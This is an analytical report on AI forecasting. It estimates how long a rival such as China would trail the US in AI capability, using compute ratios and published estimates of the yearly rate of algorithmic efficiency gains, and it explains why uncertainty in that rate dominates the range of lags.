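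In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. He says this is worth about one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models, which is the same range if a generation takes two years. A one-year lag implies tenfold growth a year, and a two-year lag implies 3.2-fold growth. At g = 3, the two-year figure fits a rival whose compute hardly grows, and the one-year figure fits one whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Alexander thinks most advances by one country quickly reach the other, so a long diffusion delay cannot explain the longer lag.

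Using the 13-fold yardstick, the lag would be just under 11 months, and a three-month delay would bring it to 12. The bottom of Alexander's range is therefore easy to defend, but the top holds only if China's compute grows far more slowly than the historical trend. His ratio also compares each country's total compute, which is a poor measure of how much the leading projects can put into one model.

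He uses the tenfold figure to argue that safety rules would barely shorten the American lead. If they add 1–2% to the cost of a training run, the American compute advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times, which by his conversion shortens the lead by three to six days.

He also describes a Chinese plan to hold the gap to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and stealing methods. He cites the Institute for Progress's ratio of 31 for compute added in 2026, but even if that ratio applied to the whole stock of compute, it would convert to a lag of only about three years at the slow end of his range. Chinese labs would fall four or five years behind only if they also had to wait an extra one to two years for American methods, so most of the plan's benefit would come from copying those methods.

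The AI Futures Project pairs a much smaller ratio with a shorter lag. In its scenario, the leading American project has 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a pooled Chinese one, and China trails by three to six months. Matching the smaller ratio to the shorter lag, and the larger to the longer, implies growth of four- to fivefold a year. The opposite pairings give 2.3-fold to 16-fold, so the check is weak, as it always is when R is close to 1. At 13-fold growth a year, the same ratios give a lag of only two to three months. The scenario's lag is longer than compute alone would explain at that rate, even though it includes Chinese theft of algorithms and finished models, which should make the lag shorter.

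Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington tightens its controls. It quotes a compute ratio of about 11 for that case, and together the two figures imply growth of 3.3- to 11-fold a year, almost the same as Alexander's. But Anthropic does not derive the lead from the ratio, and its scenario also requires the United States to stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models.

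| Source | Compute ratio | Lag | Implied yearly growth of the rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 12–24 months | 3.2–10 |
| AI Futures Project | 1.5–2 | 3–6 months | 4–5 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 12–24 months | 3.3–11 |
| 80,000 Hours | 16 | 6.5 months | about 170 |

The last row is a large outlier. 80,000 Hours reports a compute ratio of 16 and says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It doesn't claim that the lag follows from the ratio. If it did, and China's training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, g would have to be nearly 40. Part of the mismatch comes from using total compute, and part probably comes from what Chinese labs learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American labs so closely. With the same ratio of 16, that lag implies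 growth of about 12-fold a year, close to the yardstick.

Amodei used the same arithmetic to judge whether DeepSeek's V3 model was unusually cheap. He guessed that algorithmic progress cuts training costs about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it was compared with were developed, which accounts for a cost three to four times lower. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would be "on trend", and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that. By the formula, a rival with an eighth of the compute and g = 4 needs 18 months to match a model. After 12 months it can train one with half the effective compute, which matches Amodei's estimate of V3.

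### What has to be true

Pilz and colleagues require only that a given budget buy better performance each year. The formula needs much more: performance must be a function of g^t × b, with the same function and the same g for both developers. That requirement, together with the way the formula uses R, amounts to six assumptions:

- Both sides share one rate of progress, apart from the delay d. Anson Ho, who made a similar assumption in his own work, calls it "clearly false", because some labs have better algorithms and data than others. Developers now publish less, too. OpenAI described the architecture and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.
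- An improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If large runs gain more from a new method than small ones, the rival's g is lower than the leader's.
- The rival trains its own models from scratch. It may instead learn from the leader's outputs, steal the finished model or simply download it. When Meta released the parameters of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, anyone with enough hardware to run the model had a lag of zero.
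- R compares like with like. If the rival puts a larger share of its chips into its main run than the leader does, the ratio of their stocks overstates the lag.
- The rival wants the capability and starts training as soon as it can afford to. A rival that spends its compute on serving customers will arrive later than T.
- The trends are steady, so that g and h stay the same for as long as the lag lasts.

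The smooth curve behind that last assumption averages many separate discoveries. Amodei calls them compute multipliers and says frontier companies regularly find small ones (about 1.2-fold), sometimes medium ones (about twofold), and very occasionally a large one (about tenfold). A rate of g = 4 could come from seven or eight small multipliers a year, or from two medium ones. A single tenfold multiplier equals 25 months of progress at g = 3. If the leader publishes it, a rival with a tenth of the compute can match the leader's existing model as soon as the rival finishes a training run. If the leader keeps it secret, the tenfold gap in effective compute becomes hundredfold, and at g = 3 and h = 5 the lag grows from 10 months to 20.

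## How the rate of algorithmic progress is estimated

Most of the lags above use g = 3, which comes from language models trained before 2024. Analysts who looked at newer models or used other methods have put g at 6, 10, 20 and 60.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on models' release dates, test scores and estimated training compute. The samples are small because developers often keep training compute secret and tests stop being informative once models master them, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst compensates. Some analysts fit one equation to all the models and take the rate from the time term. Others pick a level of ability and track the least compute a model has needed to reach it.

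### Early estimates from image models

Hernandez and Brown got their 2020 figure by re-implementing popular open-source image classifiers and training them until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years, which gives a g of 1.7, or a halving time of about 15 months. They measured both compute and accuracy, but the result holds for only one task at one level of accuracy. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, an improvement of nearly fourfold a year.

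In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu used statistics instead of reruns. They fitted an equation in which performance depends on compute, data and time, and found the nine-month halving time mentioned earlier. They estimated each factor's contribution with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what a factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Better algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the performance gains and more compute for 30–55%.

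### A scaling law that improves with time

In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and could use the 231 that had a known loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

The rate comes out of the scaling law as follows. Take the data term, B/D^β, and suppose that better methods shrink it by a factor of e^(−r) every year while D stays the same. Doubling the data would shrink it by 2^(−β). Progress is therefore worth one doubling of the data after

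T(data) = β × ln 2 / r years

The same steps give a doubling time for parameters, which combines with the previous one to give a doubling time for compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a g of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Most people round g to 3.

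That interval assumes the equation is correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions of it, the median halving time barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a g of 256. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the preferred estimate with updated data and got 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate of 3.

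The main difficulty is that compute and methods improved together, so it's hard to tell which of them lowered the loss. Data before 2017 are also sparse. When Ho and colleagues kept only the models that were not transformers, the central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −31 to +35 months, which is too wide to support a conclusion. They also note that their rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, while no saving in their dataset reaches even 10,000-fold.

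*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact. If a developer switched to transformers once and then only built bigger models, the fit could show its methods improving every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The post estimates that better core training methods have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year. Its writer acknowledged having no experience of training language models, but the objection rests on published experiments.

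### When some labs have better methods than others

Ho and colleagues' equation treats every lab's methods as equally good on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the estimated rate. Labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in small experiments, so the size of a run may be related to the quality of its methods, which the analyst cannot see.

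If the labs with the best methods also collect the most data, the estimate of β includes gains that came from the methods. The estimate is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The opposite error is also possible. A lab with much better methods may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset and have no reason to use more, while a weaker competitor compensates with a larger one. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

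Whitfill thinks it is hard to know which effect is stronger, but he offers one clue. Experiments that varied the amount of data while holding methods fixed gave an exponent β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Doubling the data cuts the error term by 23% with the higher exponent and by only 2.7% with the lower one. If a year of better methods also cuts the error term by 2.7%, that year is worth a full doubling of the data under the lower exponent but only about a ninth of a doubling under the higher one.

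On that reading, the logarithm of the measured g is about nine times too high. A g of 3 would fall to 1.13, and a rival with fixed compute would need almost 19 years to close a tenfold gap. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass. He worked it out for data only, and Ho and colleagues had attributed their low exponent to the size of the models in their sample. In simulations he ran with the dataset sizes and dates from their study, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when methods and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

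In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho conceded that this was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding an outside event that changed labs' compute but not their methods. Without one of these, he thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on existing models.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

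Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 38 benchmarks on a single scale, an approach that Epoch AI also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

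score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025 even if they had no benchmark in common. The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

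Ho, Denain and colleagues then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To exclude the effect of better methods, the estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, within each of three generations of its Llama family. The average k was 0.168. For the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, or about six times, so g = 6.

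Dividing by k makes g very sensitive to k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a g of 4.5 and a k of 0.12 gives a g of 12. Those were the values of k for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, respectively, and using each generation's own trend in b widened the difference to 4 and 20. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 figure as suspect but gives no strong reason to leave it out. Other reasonable choices, most of them from the paper's appendix, changed g by as much.

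| How the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated g | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| k from the Llama families, models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 |
| One k for all models | 2.7–3.5 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Single regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Cheapest models at each capability level | 10 | 2–400 |

Using one k for all models gives a low rate because larger models are usually newer too, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute. The regression has trouble separating compute from time for the same reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues trusted the last row least. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in a month is equivalent to a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244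 million.

### The cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher used that least-trusted method as his main one in the December 2025 post for MIRI. He thought the *Rosetta Stone* paper ranked its methods in the wrong order, because its preferred one relied on only 12 Llama models for k. For ability, he used the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks and is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For compute, he used Epoch AI's estimates with a few corrections.

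He picked a score, such as 30, and found the first model that reached it. He then went forward in time and kept each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it. He drew a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gave the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. He repeated this for scores from 5 upwards, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

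| Index score | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute needed | Weight in Scher's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |

Scher averaged the logarithms of the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, giving no weight to the highest scores, where the data were thinnest. This gave 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, a halving time of two months. The median slope was 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. When he changed which compute estimates he accepted, most results stayed between 10-fold and 100-fold a year.

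Leaving out the row for a score of 45 would cut the higher figure, a weighted average of 57, to about 25. The line at that score starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

The method also tends to select for errors, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated will look like a record-setter, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach its level. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in the database. GPT-4 counts as the first model to reach a score of 5, although weaker models probably got there earlier with less compute, but there is no usable data on them. Starting the line at GPT-4 makes the later fall look steeper than it was.

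As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, plus 10% for later stages of training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on the tests, but took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. At 57-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits his trend. The pair alone implies about 47-fold a year. However, both models came from one developer, and Scher picked them partly because they were near the frontier of efficiency.

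Scher put catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. He chose this estimate over his own headline number after weighing that number against the earlier literature.

### Shah's objections and two forecasts

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, challenged the result in an online exchange with Scher. He first argued that it depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers, in his view, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, Scher was partly measuring how quickly others overtook wasteful developers. Shah suggested giving one figure for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The second would be more useful for estimating a lag, since a rival is usually chasing a leader with good methods.

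Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he thought this was a significant change for dropping two models and said he preferred the median.

Shah maintained that a method whose results range from 1.15-fold to 19,000-fold a year, depending on the score, is not reliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the particular number, but said that even the low end of his results was generally above the threefold rate he had previously believed, which he had taken from a study of pre-training alone. Shah largely agreed, since he also thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

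Shah gave further reasons to think Scher's figure too high. Developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models are more likely to have reasoning training, which lets them spend more compute on each answer. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks and added that his data lacks compute estimates for many proprietary models. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, and starting from o1 would have made the trend line for that level less steep. Shah thought, however, that such gaps would usually lower the estimate.

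They then both forecast the least training compute that any model would need to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Forecaster | Least compute for a score of 65 | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
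| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

Scher was surprised at how close they were. Shah added that the forecast target would itself overstate catch-up progress, so he expected the true rate to be below 13.

The date has passed, but the question cannot be answered from current scores because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and a 65 on the new version does not mark the same level of ability as a 65 did in December 2025. Answering it would require testing the small models of 2026 on the old version and estimating how much compute each of them took.

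### Checks from prices and rebuilt models

In *Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers and some from cheaper chips, so they looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

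This figure matches the 2024 estimate almost exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of running a model of a given quality falls, not the cost of training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts their figure and attributes most of it to distillation from improving frontier models.

The same post compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The post's rough breakdown is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering optimisations and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, which makes g about 1.9. Epoch AI's Ho made a similar comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took the same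 training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and calculated a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

Amodei's guess of fourfold a year seems to include gains from hardware and from running models on it more efficiently, since he contrasts it with an earlier figure of 1.68 from his team, which he says left out both. If so, an analyst who has already counted chips would count some of the same gains twice by using it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. Its engineers might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but the company is using the same share of its chips' speed as before it expanded.

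### Post-training, inference and benchmark tuning

None of these estimates fully accounts for post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, for example on human feedback or on problems with answers that a program can check. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training. Scher's index scores reflect post-training, but his compute figures mostly exclude it. He thinks most models in his sample used less than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, though Grok 4 used much more. When developers move compute from pre-training to post-training, a count that ignores post-training will make their models look more efficient than they are.

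There is little evidence to correct this with. Anthropic's safety policy puts post-training progress at threefold a year, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it. Epoch AI's analysis of early reasoning models found a one-off gain on some science and mathematics tests, equivalent to about ten times the training compute. If pre-training and post-training each improved threefold a year and the gains multiplied, g would be 9. That would be close to several of the newer estimates, but the post-training figure is close to a guess.

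When a model is distilled, the usual compute count also leaves out the larger model it learned from. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes models identified as distilled, though including them changed its central estimate only from 6 to 5. Scher includes them because developers trying to catch up will use whatever stronger models they can access. For estimating a lag, his choice is right if the rival can access the leader's outputs, but not otherwise.

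Inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions, also complicates these estimates. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they can reach a given score with less training but more inference compute. In Scher's pair of models, Qwen3-30B-A3B took eleven times less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to take the index's tests, compared with about 8.5 million for the older model. He estimates that the tests cost about eleven times more with the newer model, roughly $38 compared with $3.40. Scher also compared the two models before post-training and found them very close in ability, so not all of the saving in training compute came from longer answers.

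Scher does not think the extra cost matters much for dangerous uses, and cites a study in which an AI system developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost of running a model is large enough to matter for the hardest economically useful tasks of the day. A rival short of chips might be able to train a reasoning model but lack the chips to run many copies of it.

Benchmark tuning mostly biases the estimates upwards, because models can improve on the tests that developers watch without improving as much elsewhere. The choice of tests can have the same effect. The Artificial Analysis index gave substantial weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and uses software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models therefore look weaker than they seemed at the time, and the compute needed for "the same" ability appears to fall faster.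 Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of high estimates, because some gains do carry over to other tasks.

Loss on Wikipedia text avoids most of these problems but has the opposite weakness, because it would capture little of the gain from the data that developers now spend heavily on to improve models' reasoning. The 2024 estimate is therefore probably too low as a measure of progress in what people use models for, even if Whitfill is right that the method could have pushed it too high.

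### Where the estimates stand

After going through the literature in February 2026, Ho guessed that g is around 10 once all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his number might change from day to day. He thinks the rate is at least several-fold a year because different methods agree on that much and AI companies report similar figures. Against the higher estimates, he notes that a rate of 10 implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and don't look that different as algorithms. He isn't sure that better data are enough to explain a gain that large.

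| Estimate | Based on | g, per year | Interval | Halving time at the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models' loss, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, recalculated) | 7.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of running open models | 3 | none | 7.6 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama families) | 4.6 months |
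| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement on all the evidence | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI (Scher), overall view | Cheapest models, plus earlier literature | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 2.8 months |

Another statistical estimate that Epoch AI lists, by Whitfill and two co-authors, is threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The central estimates from the language-model studies differ by a factor of about seven, and most of the intervals overlap. The low estimates come mainly from pre-training or the price of running models, and the high ones from benchmark scores of models that include post-training. The high estimates are closer to what the lag formula needs, because a rival has to match a complete model, including its post-training, but they also reflect more benchmark tuning and more distillation.

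Later publications have mostly repeated these numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. This range matches Ho and colleagues' original interval and is much narrower than the recalculated one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no new estimate of the rate after Ho's essay.

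*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the rate to study whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. In his simulations, knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

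It is also unclear whether the rate is steady. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 data, progress looked faster after each of several cut-off years, but usually only marginally. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but their method often gave false positives on artificial data, and more compute could have produced some of the rise.

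AI systems that improve training methods could raise g further. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs of this in public records of discoveries. Two of its series track efforts to train small models more efficiently, one on text (nanoGPT) and one on images (CIFAR-10). Both include contributions from language models, but neither shows a clear change in pace. METR found this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.

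## How uncertainty in the rate widens the range of possible lags

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gave a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. For a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and no way to get more, the formula T = ln R / ln g gives a lag of 12 months if g is 10, 40 months if g is 2, and 7 months if g is 50. The older estimate of 3 gives 25 months for the same compute gap.

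### Lags for four ratios and four rates

The lags in this table are in months. They were calculated for this report from the formula and do not appear in any source. They assume that the rival's compute stays fixed and that the rival gets new methods as soon as the leader does.

| Compute ratio R | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
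| 10 | 40 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 30 | 59 | 37 | 18 | 10 |

In every row, the lag at g = 2 is 5.6 times the lag at g = 50, because ln R cancels when one lag is divided by the other. The difference between the two lags grows with R, from 10 months for a twofold gap to 48 months for a thirtyfold gap.

### Why the rate matters more than the ratio

The AI Futures Project's figures for 2024 give a US-to-China compute ratio of 5, and Anthropic quotes a ratio of about 11 for a future with tighter export controls. At g = 10, raising the ratio from 5 to 11 lengthens the lag by about half, from 8.4 months to 12.5. With the ratio held at 5, the lag falls from 28 months at the low end of Ho's interval for g to 5 months at the high end. With g fixed, the ratio would have to rise from 5 to about 8,800 to change the lag by the same factor.

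The lag is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the rate, g. Doubling the ratio always adds one halving time, but the effect of doubling the rate depends on its starting value. For a tenfold gap, raising g from 2 to 4 cuts the lag from 40 months to 20, while raising it from 25 to 50 cuts the lag only from 8.6 months to 7.1. Evidence that ruled out the slowest rates would therefore narrow the range of possible lags much more than evidence that ruled out the fastest.

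The rate matters more than the ratio because Ho's interval for the rate covers a factor of 25 and its lower end is close to 1, where the logarithm is small. With a narrower interval, the rate would matter no more than the ratio. If analysts knew that g was between 5 and 11, the lag for a tenfold gap would be between 11.5 and 17 months, and moving the ratio from 5 to 11 at a fixed rate would change the lag by the same proportion.

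The ratio can matter just as much when it is close to 1. The AI Futures Project's figures for single projects range from 1.5, if China pools its chips, to 15. At g = 10, these ratios give lags of 2 and 14 months, nearly a sevenfold difference. Combining the extremes of both inputs gives lags from about 1 month to 47 months.

### Why the average lag is misleading

An analyst who is unsure of the rate might want to calculate an average lag. Suppose she puts a 25% weight on g = 2, 50% on g = 10 and 25% on g = 50. For a tenfold gap the average is

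0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 7 = about 18 months

Her average lag of 18 months is 50% longer than the 12 months at the central rate, although her weights are balanced and the slow and fast rates, 2 and 50, are each a factor of five from the central rate of 10. The lag is proportional to 1/ln g, so the slow rate adds 28 months to the central lag while the fast one takes off only 5. If she instead averages the rates before applying the formula, she gets a g of 18 and a lag of 9.6 months.

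The problem gets much worse if she allows rates near 1. If g in the slow case is 1.1 instead of 2, that case takes 24 years and the average rises to 80 months. If g is 1.01, the average is 58 years. At exactly 1, methods do not improve and a rival with fixed compute never catches up, so there is no finite average. Her central estimate stays at 12 months throughout.

Rates this low appear inside published intervals. One variant in the *Rosetta Stone* paper has an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included distilled models in their main method, the 95% interval for the yearly gain in algorithmic quality ran from 0.0 to 0.5 on their capability scale, and a gain of zero means a g of 1. Ho thinks progress is at least several-fold a year, but even a small probability of very slow rates is enough to dominate the average lag. If his 80% interval is read as a bell curve on the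 logarithm of g, about 3% of the probability falls below 1, where the compute needed for a capability would be rising. The average lag under that curve is undefined. A simulation that drew rates from it and averaged the lags would give a different answer on every run, depending on how close the draws came to 1.

Quantiles avoid this. The lag always shortens as the rate rises, so a 10% chance that g is below 2 is also a 10% chance that the lag for a tenfold gap is above 40 months. Ho's 80% interval for the rate therefore becomes an 80% interval of 7 to 40 months for the lag. If he thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 10 as below it, the median lag is 12 months. These numbers stay the same whether g in the slowest tenth of cases is 1.9 or 1.01. An analyst can report the median with the interval, or the interval alone if she doesn't trust the median.

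Using halving times removes part of the skew, because the lag is a simple multiple of the halving time (3.3 times it for a tenfold gap). An error of ±2 months in the halving time becomes an error of about ±7 months in the lag. But analysts usually calculate the halving time by dividing by a fitted yearly improvement, so its range is skewed too. This explains the halving-time interval of −31 to +35 months that Ho and colleagues got for models that were not transformers. Yearly rates just above and just below 1 are nearly identical, but they give very long positive and very long negative halving times. On the logarithm of the rate g, they would be next to each other, on either side of zero.

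### What the published intervals measure

Published ranges for the rate describe different things, though they look alike. The last column converts each range into a lag for a tenfold gap with fixed compute.

| Estimate | Published range | What the range covers | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, preferred equation | Halving time of 4.5–14.3 months | 95% confidence interval | 15–48 |
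| Ho and colleagues, 2024, ten best equations | Halving time of 1.5–17.6 months | 95% interval across equations | 5–58 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | g of 2–37 | 95% confidence interval | 8–41 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | g of 1–50 | Lowest and highest ends for three model families | 7 to over 100 |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | g of 2–50 | One person's 80% credible interval | 7–40 |
| MIRI (Scher) | g of 2–200 | One person's 80% credible interval | 5–40 |

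A confidence interval on a fitted trend shows how much the result could have varied if the dataset had happened to include different AI models, but it assumes the equation is correct. Allowing for other equations, as the 2024 study did by pooling its ten best, widens the range of lags from 15–48 months to 5–58 months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. They estimated how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, calculated how much growth in effective compute the observed trend required, and subtracted the growth in actual compute. They attribute the remainder, about 3.5-fold a year, to algorithms. Their interval for this rate comes from resampling METR's data 10,000 times while also varying the estimated response to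 compute. They measured that response in only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the interval does not account for how other families might respond. They advise caution about applying the estimate elsewhere.

The *Rosetta Stone* range of 1 to 50 shows how much the choice of model family matters. Each of the three Llama families had its own 95% interval. The published range runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval, so it has no probability attached. All three families come from Meta, and nothing suggests that they cover the whole spread among developers. The bottom of the Llama 2 interval is about 1.3 before rounding, which gives a lag of nine years, but the published figure of 1 would mean that the rival never catches up.

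Estimates also vary with the level of capability the analyst picks. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times for image classifiers at several levels of accuracy, including 7.7 months at 60% and 0.67 months at 88%. For a tenfold gap, those are lags of 26 months and 2 months. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's two highest rates for the cheapest models, 400-fold and 300-fold a year, came from overlapping bands of capability that can share the same models, so they are not independent evidence of fast progress.

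Some of this variation may be real. Efficiency could improve faster at some levels of capability than at others, in which case an average over all levels would be the wrong rate for a rival trying to match one particular model.

Ho's 2 to 50 and Scher's 2 to 200 are credible intervals, the ranges in which each believes the rate lies with 80% probability after weighing the studies and their faults. Such an interval can include doubts that no dataset measures, but someone else could choose a different one from the same evidence. The recalculated interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study is a 95% interval, so it can't be compared directly with Ho's. Converted to 95%, again assuming a bell curve on the logarithm, Ho's interval would be wider than the study's, at about 0.85 to 117.

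### Why the intervals cannot simply be pooled

A standard way to combine several measurements is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The combined interval is narrower than any of the individual intervals, which is justified if the measurements are independent and concern the same quantity. Tadepalli pools estimates of how efficiently AI systems do a fixed task, including the 2024 language-model study, the image-classifier study and the study of inference prices by Gundlach and colleagues. Their central figures, as yearly rates, are 2.7, 2.5 and 3.2. Tadepalli takes the agreement between the training and inference figures as a reason for including both.

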